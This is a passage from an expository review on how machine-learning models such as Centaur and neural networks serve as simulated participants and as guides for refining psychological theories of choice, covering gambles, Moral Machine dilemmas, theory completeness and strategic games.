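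Much of traditional psychology would struggle to meet this standard. The 14 cognitive models in the Centaur comparison were also judged by how well they fitted people's choices, and a good fit proves neither that prospect theory is true nor that Centaur thinks. But prospect theory has the advantage of naming a cause, so a researcher can use it to work out a table like the one above and test it, whereas with Centaur someone has to propose the cause first.

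### Language models as substitute participants

Centaur could be useful for simulating participants in experiments without explaining how people make choices, as long as its behaviour is realistic. Binz and colleagues suggest trying out an experiment on the model before paying people to take part, to see which design produces the largest effect or how many participants the study will need. Other researchers use general language models in place of people in surveys and economic games. Namazova and colleagues compare the goal of simulating participants with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold and is extremely useful to biologists.

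Researchers often check a model's realism by comparing its average answer with the human average, but a match is weaker evidence than it seems. If 50 people answer 1 on a seven-point scale and 50 answer 7, a model that always answers 4 matches the average but resembles none of them. Centaur passed a stricter test on the two-step task, where separate runs of the model reproduced the human mix of people who plan ahead and people who repeat what was last rewarded.

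Even a realistic spread of answers in one condition would not show that the model responds correctly to a change in the experiment. In the horizon task, Centaur's average earnings were close to people's, but in Namazova and colleagues' test its choices did not show the effect that having more turns left has on people's choices. A researcher who had piloted that experiment on Centaur might have concluded that the effect did not exist and dropped the study.

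The model's spread of answers also affects how many participants a researcher recruits. For a simple comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb is

participants per group ≈ 16 × variance / effect²,

which gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level. Suppose the true effect is half a point and people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. The study needs 256 people in each group. If simulated participants show the same effect but have a standard deviation of only 1, the formula gives 64. A study of that size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect that the simulation had got exactly right.

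Centaur's agreement with one group of people may not extend to others. Binz and colleagues say that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. It also largely lacks information about participants' age, personality or income, so Centaur had little chance to learn how these differences affect choices.

Centaur also receives each task as a written transcript, whereas many of the original participants reacted to coloured shapes on a screen under time pressure. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given the written version to people. If people behave differently when they read about a coloured shape than when they see one, a model could match the original data without simulating how people would do the written task.

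For now, a model that substitutes for human participants is most useful where a mistake does little harm, such as finding a confusing instruction or choosing which of several designs to try first. Before using one to estimate an effect, researchers need to compare its responses with people's on similar effects that were not in its training data, including some that people show and some that they don't. Researchers still need human participants for those comparisons, and for any experiment whose result the model would predict wrongly.

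## Using a black-box model to improve a theory of choice

Centaur can also be useful without resembling a mind. Its developers used its predictions to find and correct mistakes in a readable theory of choice. Other psychologists had already done this with smaller networks, and some tested the corrected theories in new experiments. Their work is the best evidence for Breiman's advice to get accuracy first and then ask why.

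### Ten thousand gambles

Psychologists often study risky choice with pairs of gambles, such as a certain $20 against an even chance of $50 or nothing. Influential papers used a few dozen pairs, and the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021).

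A neural network with no restrictions might predict these choices well, but nobody could read a theory off it. Peterson and colleagues therefore trained several networks, most of them restricted by the assumptions of some family of theories:

- *Expected utility theory* values a gamble at V = Σ u(x)·p, where x is each payoff and p is its probability. The network learns only u, which is how much each payoff is worth to people.
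- *Prospect theory* uses V = Σ u(x)·π(p). The network also learns π, the weight people give to each probability.
- A *value-based* theory can combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but it values each gamble separately.
- A *context-dependent* theory lets the value of one gamble depend on the other.

Each family on the list assumes less than the one before. If dropping an assumption improves predictions for held-out pairs, that is evidence that people's behavior violates the assumption.

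| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, u learned | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, u and π learned | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which a model picks the gamble that most people chose. The differences look small, with the model in the third row getting about 34 more pairs in 1,000 right than the model in the first. Squared error also depends on the size of the majority, and by that measure the biggest improvement came from letting the two gambles affect each other.

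The curves that the networks learned for u and π resembled those that theorists had drawn by hand. Each extra dollar was worth a little less than the last, and people overweighted small probabilities, though much less than earlier studies had found.

Peterson and colleagues then examined what the context-dependent network had learned. Letting a payoff's value depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble hardly helped, but letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped a lot. They also looked for kinds of gamble pairs on which a classic theory did much worse than the network. In some, one gamble was better than the other in every outcome. Others offered a choice between a likely loss and a very uncertain result.

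These clues led them to the last model in the table, the mixture of theories. It has two curves for u, one with loss aversion and one without, and two for π, one that overweights small probabilities and one that leaves them unchanged. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how the curves are blended. If one gamble is plainly worse, the model assigns a fixed chance that people will choose it. The mixture predicted about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data.

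A person can interpret the four curves but not the two networks that blend them. Peterson and colleagues could identify only the features that best predicted the blend, such as the largest and smallest payoffs, so their hypothesis that people switch between strategies is plausible but not established. A blend of two curves could also approximate a single strategy that nobody has thought of.

A commentary quoted by the NOMIS Foundation, which helped fund the research, was more enthusiastic. It concluded that "the task of theory generation can be outsourced to powerful machine-learning algorithms". But Peterson and colleagues expected that turning their model into an account of how people think would still take human ingenuity.

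### Careless participants

Peterson and colleagues repeated their main analyses on 1,000 new pairs with new participants and got similar results. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test. They checked whether networks trained on these choices, which came from paid online workers, could predict choices in laboratory experiments. The context-dependent network's squared error was 0.0133 on held-out online pairs and 0.0201 on held-out laboratory pairs. The error of a network fitted to the laboratory data rose even more, from 0.0053 on laboratory pairs to 0.0277 on online pairs.

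The two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. Usually, 84% to 100% of people in the laboratory chose the better gamble, compared with 62% to 97% online. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers were simply less careful. They adjusted the laboratory network's predictions by assuming that 27.6% of the workers guessed at random and that the rest made noisier choices, with the log-odds of each choice multiplied by 0.62. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% will choose the better gamble, the noise lowers this to 86% among those who don't guess, and including the guessers lowers it to 76%. This adjustment uses only two numbers, but it closed more than half of the gap between the networks on the online data.

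Plainly worse gambles were also one of the clues that led Peterson and colleagues to the mixture of theories. Part of what they learned from their black box may therefore be about how attentive online workers are, not how people weigh risks. A replication with equally careless participants would not reveal this. Thomas and colleagues have shown that carelessness fits the data, but the two datasets have few pairs of gambles in common. Giving the same pairs to both groups would be a more direct test.

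### Scientific regret minimization

The general procedure comes from Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. "Regret" refers to errors that a better model would have avoided, and these are the only errors a theory should have to answer for. The procedure is:

1. Train a flexible model on a very large dataset.
2. Fit a readable theory to the same data.
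3. List the cases on which the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Work out what those cases have in common, and add it to the theory.
5. Repeat until the theory predicts about as well as the flexible model.
6. Test the additions in new experiments.

The gap between the theory and the data includes noise, so in a dataset with a huge number of different cases, the largest gaps will mostly be flukes. A flexible model smooths out these flukes by learning from many similar cases at once. Comparing the theory with the model instead of the data is better once the model's errors distort the gap less than the noise does, which takes a lot of data.

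Agrawal and colleagues tried this on the Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot avoid killing somebody. They used about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory gave each type of character a value and added up the values on each side. It subtracted a penalty if saving a side meant swerving, and another if the people on that side were crossing illegally.

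Three dilemmas from the first round show how the comparison works. Each percentage is the share of people who chose to kill the humans, or the share a model predicted would.

| Dilemma | Data | Theory | Network | Gap, theory and data | Gap, theory and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people, or a dog and three cats | 99.4% | 11.5% | 16.8% | 87.9 | 5.3 |
| Two women crossing illegally, or a dog and a cat | 5.1% | 59.1% | 25.8% | 54.0 | 33.3 |
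| One person crossing illegally, or one animal crossing legally | 30.1% | 69.9% | 27.2% | 39.8 | 42.7 |

The network's predictions point to the third row, where the theory is wrong because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally add up to more than the difference in value between a person and an animal. Someone working from the data would have started instead with the first row, where 99.4% of participants seem to have chosen to kill the humans. That figure is almost certainly an error, since only 11% to 26% made that choice in 44 similar dilemmas.

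So Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that people should come before animals, regardless of other circumstances. The theory converts scores into probabilities with a logistic function, so 69.9% corresponds to a score of 0.84 and 27.2% to −0.98. If the other weights stayed the same, the new principle would need a weight of about 1.8 for the theory to match the network on this dilemma. In practice, the researchers refitted all the weights together.

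After four rounds, the theory's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. The gain was modest, but the theory was still readable and had led to three findings that the researchers could test on about 2,000 new participants. They registered their predictions in advance.

- People save criminals from the car less often than other humans when the alternative is a dog. All 18 comparisons supported this.
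- People excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult is with them. Ten of 12 comparisons came out as predicted.
- If there is no crossing signal, people treat a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if he or she were crossing illegally, but give a woman or an athlete the benefit of the doubt. All eight comparisons came out as predicted.

These experiments changed one feature of a dilemma at a time, so they support causal claims about which features alter people's choices, but not about why. For example, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children because children may not know they are doing wrong, but did not test this explanation separately.

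They also relied on a person to see what the cases had in common, and they regard this as a safeguard. A network may pick up irrelevant quirks of its data, such as hospital-specific traces in medical images, and a psychologist would leave such quirks out of a theory of morality. But people tend to notice patterns they already have words for. In the first round, the researchers added six contrasts, such as young against old, that the website's designers had built into the dilemmas. Finding them again shows that the method can recover a known structure, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

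### How complete is a theory?

The procedure needs some measure of how much there is left to find. An accuracy of 55% would be remarkable for share prices and dreadful for the movements of planets, so the score alone is not enough. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error).

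The naive rule might be guessing at random. To estimate the lowest achievable error, researchers use a lookup table, which predicts that people will respond to each problem as others did in the training data. This works only if many people have faced each problem. Otherwise, researchers can use a flexible model's error as the estimate, but the lowest achievable error may be lower.

By this measure, a version of prospect theory was 95% complete at predicting how much people think a lottery is worth. The best model of how people imitate random sequences, such as coin flips, was 24% complete. A low figure suggests that the existing measurements contain regularities still to be found, while a high one suggests that researchers need to measure something new, perhaps about the individual.

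The 95% figure is consistent with Peterson and colleagues' finding that prospect theory leaves room for improvement, because completeness depends on the task. People who value lotteries one at a time have little chance to show how one gamble affects the value of another. Completeness also depends on the estimate of the limit. With guessing as the naive rule, the final Moral Machine theory is 100% complete compared with the network, but 88% complete compared with a lookup table that was right 80.4% of the time. The 88% is probably too low, because the researchers scored the table on the same data they used to build it.

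A theory that could fit any behaviour would also be 100% complete. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with *restrictiveness*, a measure of how much conceivable behaviour a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) scores a theory over the whole range of parameter values that are likely under the theory, not just the best-fitting ones, so a theory that allows many badly fitting values gets a lower score. Both measures address the kind of objection critics raised against Centaur, that a good fit means little if the model could have fitted anything.

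### Mistakes in strategic games

The most thorough recent application is to games in which two players each choose between two options and the payoffs depend on both choices. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 such games. The classical theory, Nash equilibrium, assumes that each player makes the best reply to the other's choice. Behavioural theories allow for players who think only a step or two ahead and sometimes make mistakes. In these theories, the chance of choosing option A is

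P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × [EU(A) − EU(B)])),

where EU is the expected utility of an option and a higher η means fewer mistakes. If A is better by 2 points, a player with η = 1 chooses it 88% of the time, and one with η = 0.2 only 60% of the time.

Earlier theories used the same η for every game. Zhu and colleagues kept the formula but let a neural network set η separately for each game. The completeness scores compare each model with an unrestricted network.

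| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, same η for all games | 82% |
| One step, network sets η | 91% |
| Two steps, network sets η and the mistakes players expect from opponents | 96% |

Even the 22% overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts. In the 2024 preprint, its squared error was 0.1625, compared with 0.0875 for guessing, so its completeness on that measure would be negative. The preprint gave it a positive score (24%) based on R² alone, but averaged R² and squared error to score the other models.

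Zhu and colleagues concluded that people make more mistakes in games that are harder to think through. To make this result interpretable, they used the LASSO to find features of a game that are associated with a low η, such as the number of reasoning steps needed to solve it, and combined them into an index of complexity. According to the preprint, those features account for only 33% of the variation in η. The 96% figure therefore applies to the model that contains neural networks, and a theory using only the index would presumably do worse.

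They then ran a preregistered experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people. In games with a higher index, people took longer to choose (correlation 0.23) and were less sure of their choices (0.24). Both results fit the explanation, but the index accounts for only about 5% or 6% of the variation in each measure. In the preprint, the models trained on the first experiment also predicted the new choices well. The fullest model had a squared error of 0.0081, about half that of the best theory with fixed parameters.

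This is a good test on new games, but complex games differ from simple ones in many ways, including how unequal the payoffs are. To test whether difficulty causes the mistakes, researchers could make the same game easier, for example by telling players the average payoffs, and see whether they make fewer mistakes.

### Letting a language model revise the theory

In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) tried to remove two of the procedure's requirements, a large new dataset and a person to revise the theory. They used Centaur, which was already trained, and had the language model Qwen3 make the revisions.

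Participants saw whether each of four experts approved or disapproved of two products, and judged which product was better. When an expert rated the two products differently, the expert was right 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, depending on the expert. Suppose the best expert approves only of product A and the other three approve only of product B. Someone who adds up the reliabilities picks B, by 2.1 to 0.9, while someone who follows the best expert whenever that expert has a preference picks A.

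The researchers started with simple theories like these. For each one, they identified the choices that Centaur predicted noticeably better than the theory did, gave Qwen3 those choices along with the theory's code, and asked for an improved version. After five rounds, many of the new theories gave extra weight to the best expert. In the example, someone who multiplies the best expert's 0.9 by more than about 2.3 will switch from B to A. The two original strategies become the ends of a scale, and people can be anywhere along it.

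Binz and colleagues scored the theories by AIC, which measures how badly a theory fits and adds a penalty for each parameter, so lower scores are better. The average final theory scored 80.7, Centaur 72.5 and the best theory 71.7. But the best theory was picked from 30 runs and scored on the same choices that Qwen3 had used for its revisions. AIC doesn't penalise repeated attempts, so the comparison with Centaur somewhat favours the best theory. The paper reports no new experiment, and the idea of a scale between the two strategies was already in the literature.

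The procedure also has a problem specific to Centaur. It assumes that the black box predicts better because the theory omits something about the task. If Centaur predicts better because it uses a participant's tendency to repeat the same answer, revising the theory of how people weigh experts is the wrong response.

Two later projects have made less progress on explanation so far. *OptScientist* (2026) automates the search for a formula describing repeated choices between gambles. One of its programs proposes variables taken from existing theories, and another looks for ways to combine them. The resulting formula includes a comparison between the payoff people received and the one they would have received from the other gamble. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) found that, across nine studies of reading code,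 Centaur predicted programmers' answers better than the original Llama did. Centaur also relied less than Llama on a participant's earlier answers, which makes it a more promising guide for developing better theories, a step that Lehmen and colleagues leave to future work.

### Integrative modelling

In 2017, Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts argued in *Science* that social scientists had neglected prediction. They also warned that the same outcome can seem very predictable or hardly so, depending on how researchers set up the task and measure success. In 2021, Hofman, Watts and ten colleagues, including Griffiths, Salganik and Yarkoni, proposed a way to combine prediction with explanation in *Nature*. They sort research by whether it focuses on particular effects or on predicting outcomes, and by whether it covers situations that have changed, for instance because somebody intervened.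 The table includes an example of each kind.

| | Situation stays the same | Situation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on particular effects | *Descriptive:* how much longer do college graduates live? | *Explanatory:* do counties release more emails if they hear that their peers have done so? |
| Focus on predicting outcomes | *Predictive:* who will have a child in the next three years? | *Integrative:* how will people choose in a kind of dilemma that nobody has given them before? |

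Hofman and colleagues made three practical proposals. Researchers should do more integrative work, which is rare. They should label each contribution by type and by how detailed its predictions are, so that readers don't mistake a forecast for a causal claim. The social and computer sciences should also share open-science practices, such as committing to a test before seeing its result.

Agrawal and colleagues changed specific features and predicted the effect of each change, which makes their experiments integrative on a small scale. The theory of gambles is less clearly integrative. It did well on new pairs of gambles, but networks trained on the same data were less accurate when the participants were people in a laboratory instead of online workers.

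The sociologist Nate Breznau, in a published comment on the 2021 paper, called its guidelines sound but doubted whether prediction can serve the goals of most social scientists. One reason for doubt is that the method needs a lot of data. On small samples of the Moral Machine decisions, the readable theories predicted better than the network, so the network could not have shown where they were wrong. The same happened with gambles when Peterson and colleagues trained their networks on only as many pairs as earlier studies had used. Psychologists can solve this by recruiting more people online, but political scientists do not have 10,000 civil wars to study. They also cannot run the follow-up experiment, so even if a black box revealed a gap in their theories, they would need other evidence about the cause.
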